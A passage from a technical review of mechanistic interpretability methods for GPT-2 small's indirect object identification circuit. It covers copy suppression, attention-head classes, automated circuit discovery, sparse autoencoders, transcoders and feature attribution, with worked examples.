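The evidence comes from the head's weights as well as its behaviour. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended only to a given token. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also gave the head a query that consisted only of the direction for predicting a given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was that token's own. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the token's input vector, so the head seems to attend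 to words that the model is predicting, not just to copies of the current word.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything else that the head does. From each source position, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token there, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head has the greatest effect. These are strong results for a single head on ordinary text, where it could do many different things, but they leave nearly a quarter of the overall effect unexplained. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't say precisely when or how much the suppression occurs.

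Copy suppression explains part of the recovery after the name movers are disabled. If nothing writes "Mary" into the residual stream, the negative heads have less to suppress, and the logit difference rises by the amount they no longer subtract. McDougall and colleagues disabled the name movers, measured how much each later head's contribution changed, and attributed 39% of the total recovery to the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. These two heads also compensate for each other, because removing 10.7 leaves a stronger prediction for 11.10 to suppress.

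The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops. McDougall and colleagues removed the component along Mary's logit direction from what the backup heads receive from the name movers and head 10.7. Most of the backup heads hardly changed, so they aren't simply responding to the prediction of "Mary". Some other part of the name movers' output must control them, but no one has identified it yet.

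Researchers also haven't settled why copy suppression develops. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which supports the idea of hedging. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head may instead correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or cancel a tendency to repeat the current word, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for reading and predicting tokens. Neither that shared matrix nor dropout can fully explain copy suppression, because they found a weaker form of it in Pythia models, which have neither.

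### The seven classes

Wang and colleagues count 26 heads and list each one in the paper's text, but the abstract in the ICLR 2023 conference listing gives 28.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | S1 | Which name came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0; fuzzy: 0.10 | S2 | S1 | That the name is repeated, and where it first stood |
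| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; fuzzy: 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | Token after S1 | The same information, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Token and position signals that steer the name movers away from S1 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | A higher logit for the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | A lower logit for the name they attend to |
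| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head | Mostly a higher logit for a name, chiefly when the name movers are disabled |

On the John-first prompt, heads at S2 detect that "John" occurred before and record where. S-inhibition heads carry this information to END, and the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name. The negative name movers partly reduce the resulting advantage of "Mary" over "John". The "fuzzy" heads and most of the backups are less certain members of the circuit than the rest, because Wang and colleagues studied them less closely and their individual effects are small.

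### Searching for heads automatically

This search took many rounds of patching and a good deal of human judgment. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model as a graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each component it tries to remove every incoming edge by replacing what the edge carries with its value on a contrast prompt. The edge stays out if

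KL(model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(model ‖ circuit with the edge) < τ

where KL compares the output distributions and τ is a threshold that the user sets. A high threshold produces a small circuit.

With ABC prompts as the contrast and a threshold of τ = 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads in eight minutes, all of them among the 26 in the published circuit. These nine form a chain that can complete the task. Conmy and colleagues are inconsistent about which classes of head the nine cover. They include previous token heads in one appendix but write in the next that the run missed them. Either way, nine heads are not the whole circuit, so Sawant and Krejčí overstate the result when they write that ACDC rediscovered the complete IOI circuit.

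Lowering the threshold recovers more of the circuit but also brings in heads outside it. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including some from the negative name movers. It also kept heads such as 9.2 and 11.11, which are not in the published circuit. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference instead of KL divergence, the algorithm didn't find the negative heads at any threshold. That makes sense, because removing a head that lowers the logit difference looks like an improvement.

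The results depend heavily on the choice of measure and replacement value. Conmy and colleagues scored each method by how well it separates the published circuit's edges from all others, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. For IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and ABC prompts, but 0.589 with logit difference and 0.539 with KL divergence and zero ablation. Someone studying an unknown circuit couldn't use this test to choose a setting, because they would have no published circuit to compare against.

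ACDC is also slow, because every edge needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of each edge from a gradient, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe. If e is the activation that an edge carries and L is the logit difference, the estimate is

score = (e on the contrast prompt − e on the original prompt) · ∂L/∂e

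The gradient ∂L/∂e measures how fast the logit difference changes as e begins to change. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the values needed to score every edge. The user then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top ones, so the method can keep harmful heads as well as helpful ones.

On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Edges from name movers mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from negative name movers mostly had positive ones. Scores for edges from previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads centred on zero. So the method identifies the end of the circuit clearly but probably identifies the earlier parts less clearly. It had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tried.

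The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, but often it isn't. On a different task, in which a small model completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues found that estimated effects correlated only weakly with actual effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. The method can also underestimate effects. Suppose that moving an activation a fraction λ of the way to its contrast value changes the logit difference to 3.5 − 2λ². The full change lowers it by 2, but the slope at λ = 0 is zero, so the method would score the edge as unimportant. A later version by Hanna and colleagues (2024) uses integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points along the way. In this invented example, the slopes at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are −0.4, −1.2, −2.0, −2.8 and −3.6, which average to the correct −2.

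In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) searched for the circuit's heads without patching. They recorded every head's output on IOI prompts and on prompts with a third name, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on just ten of these examples. For each head and prompt, they kept only the index of the strongest feature as a code. A head whose codes on IOI prompts rarely occur on the other prompts is probably doing something specific to IOI, so the method places it in the circuit.

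The process takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. It found a circuit of 40 heads, including the negative name movers, with a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because O'Neill and Bui chose the cut-off that best matched the published circuit, which nobody could do for an unknown one. At least 14 of the 40 heads are also outside the published 26. Their AUC on IOI was higher than ACDC's, but they averaged ACDC's scores over KL divergence and logit difference, and ACDC does badly with logit difference. A head's codes can also differ between two kinds of prompt without affecting the answer, and only an intervention can rule that out.

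No method is clearly best. For now, the safest procedure seems to be ranking edges by attribution patching with integrated gradients, then testing the top ones with actual patching. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges kept by attribution patching worked better than attribution patching alone, but only on the code task. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* still presents integrated gradients as the refinement of edge attribution patching. O'Neill and Bui's approach matched or beat plain edge attribution patching on IOI, but they left the comparison with the integrated-gradients version to future work.

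IOI is also becoming less useful as a test for such methods, particularly when the searcher is a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and gives head numbers that it attributes to earlier publications. The answer credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering John's logit, when they mainly affect the name movers' attention. An agent that can recall most of a published circuit could score well on IOI without discovering anything by experiment.

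### What a map of heads leaves out

These automated methods return a list of components or connections, but someone still has to work out what each component does. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies the task in a different type of model, describes this as their main drawback.

Even the circuit found by hand has large gaps. It contains no MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running in their main experiments. Disabling the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference. Disabling any other single MLP layer has little effect, but disabling all the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The model therefore needs its later MLP layers for IOI, but the circuit doesn't show what they do. It also doesn't fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2.

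The most important unanswered question is what the position signal encodes. The patching experiments show which heads carry it and that reversing it reverses the answer. But they replace a head's whole output, a vector of 768 numbers, so they can't show which part of that vector matters or what it encodes. The signal could record S1's absolute position, its distance from S2 (which Wang and colleagues thought most likely), or whether the repeated name came first or second. Telling these apart requires changing one part of the output while leaving the rest as it was.

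## Splitting activations into features and checking the split

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the position signal from everything else in the same vector. They must first choose which of the model's activations to decompose, then check that the sum of features works in place of the original activation on IOI prompts.

### Choosing what to decompose

The residual stream is the obvious place to train an SAE, because every later component reads from it. An SAE trained on the stream just before layer 9 can describe everything at position 4 that a name mover's key could depend on. But the stream mixes the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature found there could have come from any of them.

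A circuit diagram needs to show where each feature came from. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, therefore split up what each part of GPT-2 small writes into the stream. The stream x at any point is then

x = (features written by all earlier parts) + (their error terms) + (the position vector)

For attention layers, Kissane and colleagues applied the SAE earlier, before each head multiplies its weighted sum of values by its output matrix. They concatenated the weighted sums from a layer's twelve heads and trained one SAE per layer on the resulting 768 numbers. A separate SAE for each head would have trouble with features that several heads write together. Training after the output matrix should find much the same features, because that step is linear, but the heads' contributions would already be summed and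 could not be separated.

Most of these dictionaries have 24,576 features, and those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. Kissane and colleagues trained them on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, so nothing in the training was specific to IOI.

### Finding the head that writes a feature

Because the heads stay side by side, each feature direction dᵢ also splits into twelve slices of 64 numbers, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Kissane and colleagues turn the lengths into shares:

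share of head k in feature i = ‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / ( ‖dᵢ,₁‖ + … + ‖dᵢ,₁₂‖ )

In an invented layer with three heads of two numbers each, the feature direction (0.8, 0 | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0) has one slice per head. The slices have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the heads' shares are 57%, 43% and 0%. These shares depend only on the SAE's weights, so they describe which heads tend to write the feature, but the second head may contribute nothing on a particular prompt.

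Kissane and colleagues tested the score in a small two-layer model with a known induction head. Of the 586 features in which this head had a share of at least 60%, 450 behaved like induction features, compared with 3 of 500 features in which its share was below 10%. In GPT-2 small, the shares are consistent with earlier patching results for the IOI heads. Features that raise the logit of an earlier name are attributed to heads 9.6 and 9.9, which are name movers, and features that suppress an earlier word are attributed to head 10.7.

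Researchers can also start from a head and look up the features in which it has the largest share. For head 10.2, a backup name mover, these include features for copying digits and for completing web addresses. Kissane and colleagues ablated each head in layer 10 on prompts for these two tasks. Removing 10.2 hurt performance most on both, confirming that the head contributes to the tasks its SAE features suggested.

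The same method separated two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.5 gives the expected token an average attention weight of about 0.7 after a single matching word. Head 5.1's weight stays below 0.3 until at least two consecutive words match, then rises above 0.7. Only one word, "John", matches in the running example, which may be why the IOI circuit includes 5.5 but not 5.1.

Looking up features by head misses those that no single head dominates. In the two-layer model, for example, three heads each contribute substantially to a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which".

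### Transcoders for the MLP layers

An SAE on an MLP layer's output can show which features the layer wrote, but not which incoming features caused them. Everything that enters the layer passes through its neurons, and their non-linear function makes the effect of one incoming feature depend on all the others. Ge and colleagues get around this with a transcoder, which replaces the layer instead of describing its output. Written in the same form, the two networks differ in one place:

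| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features | f = ReLU( W x + b ) | f = ReLU( W x + b ) |
| Output | x̂ = D f | ŷ = D f |
| Loss | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ( f₁ + … + fₙ ) | ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ ( f₁ + … + fₙ ) |

Here x is the input vector, y is the MLP layer's output for x, and the columns of D are the feature directions. A transcoder is trained to predict y from x, rather than to reconstruct x as an SAE is.

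With a transcoder, the link between two features has a fixed weight. Suppose an earlier feature has direction d, and a transcoder feature's row of W is w, with w · d = 0.5. Whenever the earlier feature has strength 3, it adds 1.5 to the sum inside the ReLU, whatever else the prompt contains. The transcoder still applies a non-linear step, but it does so after this sum and on units that are meant to be readable.

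A circuit traced through a transcoder describes the transcoder rather than the MLP layer it replaces. The transcoder may predict the layer's output well but compute it by different steps, and it has its own error term, y − ŷ. This matters for IOI because disabling the first MLP layer alone reverses which of the two names the model ranks higher.

Two details of training also affect what such a dictionary can find. The penalty on feature strengths makes every active feature a little too weak. For a single feature with true strength g and estimated strength f, the loss is (g − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = g − λ/2. Ge and colleagues correct for this by retraining the feature directions and a scale factor for each feature without the penalty. They also discard any feature that is active on fewer than one token in a million, because they consider such features trivial and tied to specific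 words in specific contexts. This cutoff is reasonable for a general dictionary, but IOI depends on individual names, so some of the features it needs could be very rare.

### Putting the reconstruction into the model

The usual score for an SAE is the share of the model's loss that it recovers on ordinary text:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

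"With zeros" refers to zero ablation of the layer's output. A score of 80% means that the reconstruction does a fifth of the damage that zeroing does. This is an average over all kinds of text, so a dictionary can score well and still lose what the model needs for IOI. Kissane and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on IOI prompts:

1. Run the model normally and record the logit difference and the full output distribution.
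2. Run it again with one layer's attention output replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the error term.
3. Compare the logit difference with the normal one, and measure the KL divergence between the two output distributions.
4. Repeat with the layer's attention output replaced by its mean over ABC prompts.

The last step roughly measures how much the layer matters. If replacing the activations with their mean does almost no harm, a good result for the reconstruction proves little.

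The results don't follow the general scores:

| Layers | Loss recovered on web text | Features judged interpretable | Logit difference on IOI with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 97% | Clearly lower |
| 1–6 | 78–90% | 77–97% | About normal |
| 7–8 | 76–83% | 60–70% | Clearly lower |
| 9–11 | 83–89% | 63–80% | Higher, with a high KL divergence |

The standard scores are a poor guide to which dictionaries work on IOI. Layer 0's dictionary has the best score on web text but fails on IOI. The average loss recovered is nearly the same for layers 1 to 6 (84.5%) and layers 7 to 11 (83.2%), but only the first group works on IOI. The share of interpretable features does fall in the later layers, but that measure relies on raters' judgments of 30 features per layer.

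Replacing several layers at once with their reconstructions gave the same result. The reconstructions were adequate for the layers with previous token heads (2 and 4) and induction heads (5 and 6), but not for those with S-inhibition heads (7 and 8) or name movers (9 to 11). Kissane and colleagues concluded that they could not study an end-to-end feature circuit for IOI with these SAEs. The SAEs can still be used to examine how the model detects the repeated name.

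A reconstruction should reproduce the model's behaviour, including whatever lowers its preference for "Mary", so the higher logit difference in the late layers is an error rather than an improvement. If an SAE drops what negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 write, the model prefers "Mary" more strongly than it should. Kissane and colleagues suspect this happened but didn't test it. It could explain the increase in layers 10 and 11, but not in layer 9, which contains neither head. The high KL divergence is the clearer evidence that the reconstructions changed the model's predictions, and someone who measured only the logit difference could have missed the change.

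Kissane and colleagues suggest that the middle layers do better because they use general features, such as one for a repeated token, which occur in all sorts of text. The late layers would need a separate feature for each name, such as "Mary comes next". There are many more of these and each is rare, so an SAE's training data contains few examples of any one. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't account for layer 0, where the dictionary also fails on IOI.

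### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

A reconstruction that passes this check could still be made of features that don't correspond to anything the model uses separately. Nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda made a substitute from what was already known about the circuit. They labelled each prompt with its IO name, its S name and the order of the two names, and assumed that an activation a is roughly a sum of one vector for each label. For the John-first prompt:

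a ≈ ā + u(IO is Mary) + u(S is John) + u(John-first)

Here ā is the average activation over all prompts. The vector u(IO is Mary) is the average activation over prompts whose IO name is Mary, minus ā, and the other vectors are computed the same way. Simple averages work because the three labels vary independently in the dataset. Subtracting u(John-first) and adding u(Mary-first) edits the position signal alone.

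Makelov and colleagues computed these dictionaries from 20,000 prompts for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit. When they instead labelled prompts by the first, second and third name, the approximation was poor. This suggests that these heads represent names more by their role in the task than by their place in the sequence.

They then compared SAEs with this yardstick in three ways.

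The test of approximation replaces the activation with its reconstruction, as Kissane and colleagues did, and separately removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average and the error term. If the features contain everything the task needs, this removal should lower the logit difference as much as replacing the activation with its average. Suppose the logit difference is normally 3.3, falls to 0.3 with the average alone, and falls to 0.9 with the average and the error term. The score is then 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8, which is below 1 because some information about the names remained in the error term.

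The test of control measures how many features one must swap to change a single label. An algorithm removes features from the activation and adds features from a prompt that differs only in that label, choosing the ones that bring the two activations closest together. The edit succeeds if the model then makes the same prediction as when the other prompt's whole activation is patched in. The test doesn't require interpreting the features, so a dictionary could do well even if it described "Mary" with one feature for female names and a small correction for the individual name.

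The interpretability test measures how well a feature's activity matches descriptions built from the labels, such as "the IO name is Mary". Suppose Mary is the IO name in 60 prompts, and a feature is active on 36 of those and on 4 others. Its precision is 36/40 = 0.9 and its recall is 36/60 = 0.6. The F₁ score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72.

| | Supervised dictionary | SAEs trained on IOI prompts | SAEs trained on web text |
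|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Good, with three features per activation | Significantly worse, but not disastrous | Notably worse again |
| Control | Over 80% agreement after swapping one feature | Can edit the order and, slightly, the IO name, but with more features | Often needs 32 or more features for a clear effect |
| Interpretability | Perfect by construction | Many features match a description | Many features match, and of similar kinds |

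The SAEs trained on web text do well on interpretability and badly on control, so a feature with a readable label may not be useful for changing the model's behaviour. Edits with these SAEs often discarded nearly the whole reconstruction, which comes close to replacing the activation outright. They gave about as much control as edits with SAEs whose feature directions were random and never trained. This is a poor result, even though the comparison slightly favours the random-direction SAEs, which learned the strengths of their features from IOI prompts.

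Results for the S name are less clear even with the supervised dictionary. In many places, editing that name hardly changes the model's prediction, so making no edit usually gives the same prediction as the correct edit.

These findings don't contradict the good reconstructions in layers 1 to 6. Makelov and colleagues trained their SAEs on separate parts of individual heads, did not tune them exhaustively, and tested for more than whether the reconstruction preserves the model's answer. Their test is also limited because it relies on labels that people chose after Wang and colleagues had worked out the circuit, and an SAE could split the activation differently and be equally correct. Such labels wouldn't exist for an unknown task.

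### Hidden and shattered features

Makelov and colleagues describe two ways in which the SAEs trained on IOI prompts went wrong, both in the queries of name mover 10.0.

One problem Makelov and colleagues found is feature occlusion, where an SAE misses something the model uses because something slightly larger is present in the same vector. The queries they examined contain information about both the IO name and the S name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, the SAEs found clear features for many individual IO names but few for S names, even though the vectors for IO names are only slightly longer than those for S names. The more the researchers shrank the IO vectors, using the supervised dictionary, the more S names the SAEs found.

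The other is over-splitting. The order of the names has two values, so two features should be enough, but the SAEs produced ten or more. Each was active on a small set of prompts with the same order and no other clear property in common. Different random starts and different training data gave similar fragments more often than chance would, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. In a toy model with two clusters of points, many randomly placed features achieved a lower loss than one feature per cluster, even with unlimited data. More training data would therefore not necessarily fix the problem, because splitting can lower the loss.

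Over-splitting is a particular risk for the position signal. If an SAE splits the signal into many features, each could look unimportant when ablated alone, even though together they determine the answer.

### Ordinary neurons as an alternative

Splitting activations into features adds work and error terms, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting circuits are simpler than those built from the model's own units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether they are. Earlier comparisons had often treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its "neurons". This paper instead uses the activations inside the layer, before its final matrix. The non-linear function acts on each of these activations separately, which encourages meaningful directions to line up with individual neurons, but not with the output coordinates.

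Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones, and set each of the others to its average value. Circuits made from the inner activations were about a hundred times smaller than those made from output coordinates. With a better method of estimating effects, they found a circuit of about 200 neurons that was as compact as the circuits built from SAE features. These neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost abolished it. Results from two Gemma 2 models gave further support.

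In another test, Arora and colleagues traced how the Llama model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups as in earlier work with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. This is good evidence that neurons can support such a diagram, although they knew which groups to look for.

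The claim is about how few neurons a task needs, not whether each neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that responds to four unrelated things can still belong to a very small circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The claim also does not extend to attention. Arora and colleagues held the attention weights fixed when estimating effects and included attention outputs only as a comparison. The known IOI circuit consists entirely of attention heads, so the finding offers no replacement for attention-output SAEs there. It is more relevant to GPT-2 small's MLP layers, whose part in IOI is still largely unexplained. A search over neurons in those layers would need no transcoder and would have no error term, but it might not find an equally small circuit, because GPT-2 small has an older MLP design. Arora and colleagues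 suggest that newer designs, in which one set of values in the MLP layer scales another, may have made neurons sparser.

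## Computing how features affect one another

A dictionary turns an activation into a list of active features, but a circuit also includes the links between them. Measuring a link means computing how much of a later feature's strength comes from an earlier one. The calculation is exact when everything between the two features is linear, so most methods begin by making it linear.

### The linear case

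In GPT-2 small, the path from one feature to another can run through attention heads, MLP layers and layer normalisation, each of which contains a non-linear step. Transcoders replace the MLP layers. To handle attention and layer normalisation, researchers run the model once on a prompt, record the attention weights and the numbers by which layer normalisation divides, and "freeze" these values, which means treating them as constants. A frozen head is linear because it multiplies the residual stream at each source position by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight.

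Suppose that an upstream feature has strength f and direction d at position s, and that a downstream feature at position t has the encoder row w. Through one head, the upstream feature adds the following amount to the sum inside the downstream feature's ReLU:

contribution = f × A(t, s) × ( w · O V d )

The number in brackets comes from the weights of the model and the dictionaries, so it is the same on every prompt. The formula omits the normalisation constants, which only rescale the result. If several heads connect the two features, their contributions add up. A feature can also affect another at the same position directly through the residual stream, contributing f × (w · d). The edge weight is the amount that each unit of the upstream feature adds, calculated by dividing the contribution by f.

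Because the weights are fixed, a graph computed on one prompt can help predict which features will be active on others. Ge and colleagues argue that if a feature's main contributor is active on a new prompt, the feature will probably be active there too, unless something with a negative edge counteracts it. If the link runs through attention, the head must also attend to a similar place.

Here is an invented graph of four features. A is active at S1, and B, C and T are active at S2. A head attends from S2 to S1 with weight 0.5, and the fixed number for A and C is 2.0, so the edge from A to C has weight 1.0. B has edges of −1.0 to C and 1.0 to T, and C has an edge of 1.0 to T. C and T each have a bias of −0.5.

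A = 4, B = 3

C = ReLU( 4 × 1.0 − 3 × 1.0 − 0.5 ) = 0.5

T = ReLU( 3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 ) = 3.0

A contributes 4 to a feature whose final strength is 0.5, or 800% of that strength. Shares above 100% are normal when negative edges cancel part of the positive contributions. Ge and colleagues found such shares in GPT-2 small, for a feature that is active inside square brackets. In text of the form "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for the opening bracket supplied 104.1% of the in-bracket feature's strength at "1". At "3", which follows an inner closing bracket, the share was 314.2%, because features for closing brackets made negative contributions.

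Contributions are exact over one step, but over several steps the ReLU can make them a badly wrong estimate of what would happen if a feature were absent. Multiplying along the path from A through C to T gives 4 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 4, which suggests that T would collapse without A. But if A is zero, C's sum becomes −3.5, the ReLU turns that into 0, and T falls only from 3.0 to 2.5. If B is removed instead, C rises to 3.5 because nothing suppresses it any more, but T stays at 3.0.

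### Following one feature backwards

Kissane and colleagues use these contributions in a procedure called recursive direct feature attribution (RDFA), which starts from one feature and works back towards the input tokens:

1. Choose an attention-output feature that is active at some destination position. Before the ReLU and leaving out biases, its strength is w · z, where z is the vector of joined weighted sums that the SAE decomposes.
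2. Split this number by source position. Each head's weighted sum is already a sum over positions, so the split is exact once the attention weights are frozen.
3. Pick a source position with a large share. Split that share among the features of a residual-stream SAE at this position, plus the SAE's bias and error term.
4. Pick one of those features. Split its own strength among everything that wrote to the stream earlier, namely the token's vector, the position's vector, and the attention and MLP layers.
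5. Split the share of an earlier attention layer among that layer's attention-output features.
6. Pick one of these, treat the source position as the new destination, and return to step 1.

One demonstration uses the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", where the model should predict "he". The most active attention-output feature in layer 10 at the last token gets 0.52 of its strength from "is" and 0.31 from "friend", but only 0.11 from "Dave". The contribution from "is" traces back to a layer 2 feature that marks a word coming just after "Dave". So the model first moved information about Dave to "is", then later moved it from there to the last token.

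The path the researchers followed is easy to interpret, but it is one of many. At "is", the error term has the largest share (0.13), while the feature they followed has 0.06. The biggest contributor to that feature was the layer 5 MLP. The tracing stops there because the procedure uses no transcoders and can't pass through an MLP layer. RDFA seems best suited to exploring a prompt by hand, and it doesn't determine which features belong in a circuit.

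### Pruning during the backward pass

Ge and colleagues automate that decision. In their graph of SAE and transcoder features, each node v gets an attribution score with respect to a target T, such as a logit:

score(v) = a(v) × ∂a(T)/∂a(v)

Here a(v) is the node's activation. (The definition printed in the paper has the two symbols in the gradient the wrong way round, but the algorithm in its appendix uses this form.)

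The usual approach computes all scores in one backward pass and then deletes the nodes that score below a threshold τ. Hierarchical attribution deletes them during the pass:

1. Run the model on the prompt with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and record the active features.
2. Delete all error terms, since nobody can interpret them.
3. Give the target a gradient of 1 and move backwards through the graph. At each node, add up the gradients that arrive from the surviving nodes it feeds, each multiplied by the edge weight.
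4. Multiply the result by the node's activation. If the score is below τ, delete the node and set its gradient to zero, so that it passes nothing further back.
5. When the pass ends, the surviving nodes are the circuit.

The invented graph shows how much the order can matter. Before any pruning, A scores 4, C scores 0.5, and B scores 3 × (1.0 − 1.0) = 0 because its direct effect on T cancels its effect through C. Pruning afterwards with τ = 1 keeps A and deletes B and C. But A reached T only through C, so the remaining graph has no path to T and explains none of T's activation.

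Hierarchical attribution reaches C first and deletes it. The gradient at B then comes only from the direct edge and equals 1.0, so B scores 3 and stays. A receives no gradient, so the method deletes it too. The remaining graph is a single edge from B to T, which accounts for 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 of T's 3.0.

The advantage of hierarchical attribution in this constructed example also appears on real data. Ge and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 IOI prompts at 30 thresholds. For a given number of nodes, the graphs from hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the answer's logit.

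Ge and colleagues measure recovery by adding up the scores of the graph's starting nodes. In a linear graph, this sum equals the target's activation, provided that biases also count as starting nodes. They consider it an advantage that the method needs no ablation and so can't trigger backup heads. But without ablation, the score is weak evidence of how much the target depends on the circuit. In the invented example, B is the whole circuit, yet removing B from the full graph doesn't change T.

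The threshold applies to the signed score, so the method also deletes every node that lowers the target. If the target is Mary's logit, the method will delete features written by the negative name movers, even though those heads have a large effect on that logit. Deleting the error terms is another drawback, because they are known to help the model's performance.

### Estimating effects with gradients

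Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, kept the model's non-linear steps and estimated effects instead of calculating them exactly. Their procedure closely resembles edge attribution patching, with features in place of heads:

1. Write every attention output, MLP output and residual-stream vector as a sum of SAE features plus an error term. Treat the features and the error terms as nodes.
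2. Run a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and record all nodes on both. Choose a measure m, such as the difference in log probability between "are" and "is".
3. Estimate how far m would move if a node took its value from the contrast prompt. As in edge attribution patching, this is the change in the node's value times the gradient of m.
4. Average over the examples and keep the nodes whose effect is larger than a threshold in either direction.
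5. Estimate the edge from u to v as the change in u, times the gradient of v with respect to u, times the gradient of m with respect to v. For an edge that links the residual stream in one layer directly to the next, subtract the part that runs through the attention or MLP layer in between, so that nothing counts twice. Keep the edges above a second threshold.

If there is only one prompt, zero replaces the contrast value. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate in step 3 is accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, with ten points between the two values.

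The table applies each method to the invented graph, with zero as the contrast value.

| Node | Actual fall in T if the node is zero | Gradient score | Hierarchical attribution, τ = 1 | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | Deleted | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | Kept, with a score of 3 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Deleted | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients come close to the true value for A because C is active at only one of the ten points, so the other nine gradients are zero. Hierarchical attribution gives nearly the opposite ranking. It correctly shows that B supplies most of T's activation on this run, but its graph would mislead someone who read it as a list of what T depends on.

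Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and not on IOI. They set every node outside the circuit to its average value and computed

faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(empty) ) / ( m(model) − m(empty) )

where the empty circuit has all nodes at their averages. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. Removing just a few of the circuit's nodes abolished the performance.

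There are reasons to read these figures cautiously. Marks and colleagues left everything before layer 2 intact, because the early nodes respond to specific words and the held-out sentences use different ones. The feature circuits also contain error terms, each of which is a whole vector and so not comparable to one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model, though removing those of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. Marks and colleagues also included output coordinates among their "neurons", and Arora and colleagues later showed that these inflate neuron circuits. The circuit that Marks and colleagues inspected in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", was small enough to read, with 86 nodes, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, so it left out most of the behaviour.

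### Explaining where a head looks

Frozen attention weights still need an explanation. Ge and colleagues write that any function multiplying its input by a matrix W(x) looks linear once W(x) is held constant, and that the resulting contributions are trivial unless someone also explains what produced W(x).

For attention, an exact explanation is available up to the softmax. The score between a destination t and a source s is q(t) · k(s), and both vectors are linear in the residual stream, apart from normalisation. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

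score(t, s) = sum over i and j of fᵢ(t) × fⱼ(s) × ( Q dᵢ · K dⱼ )

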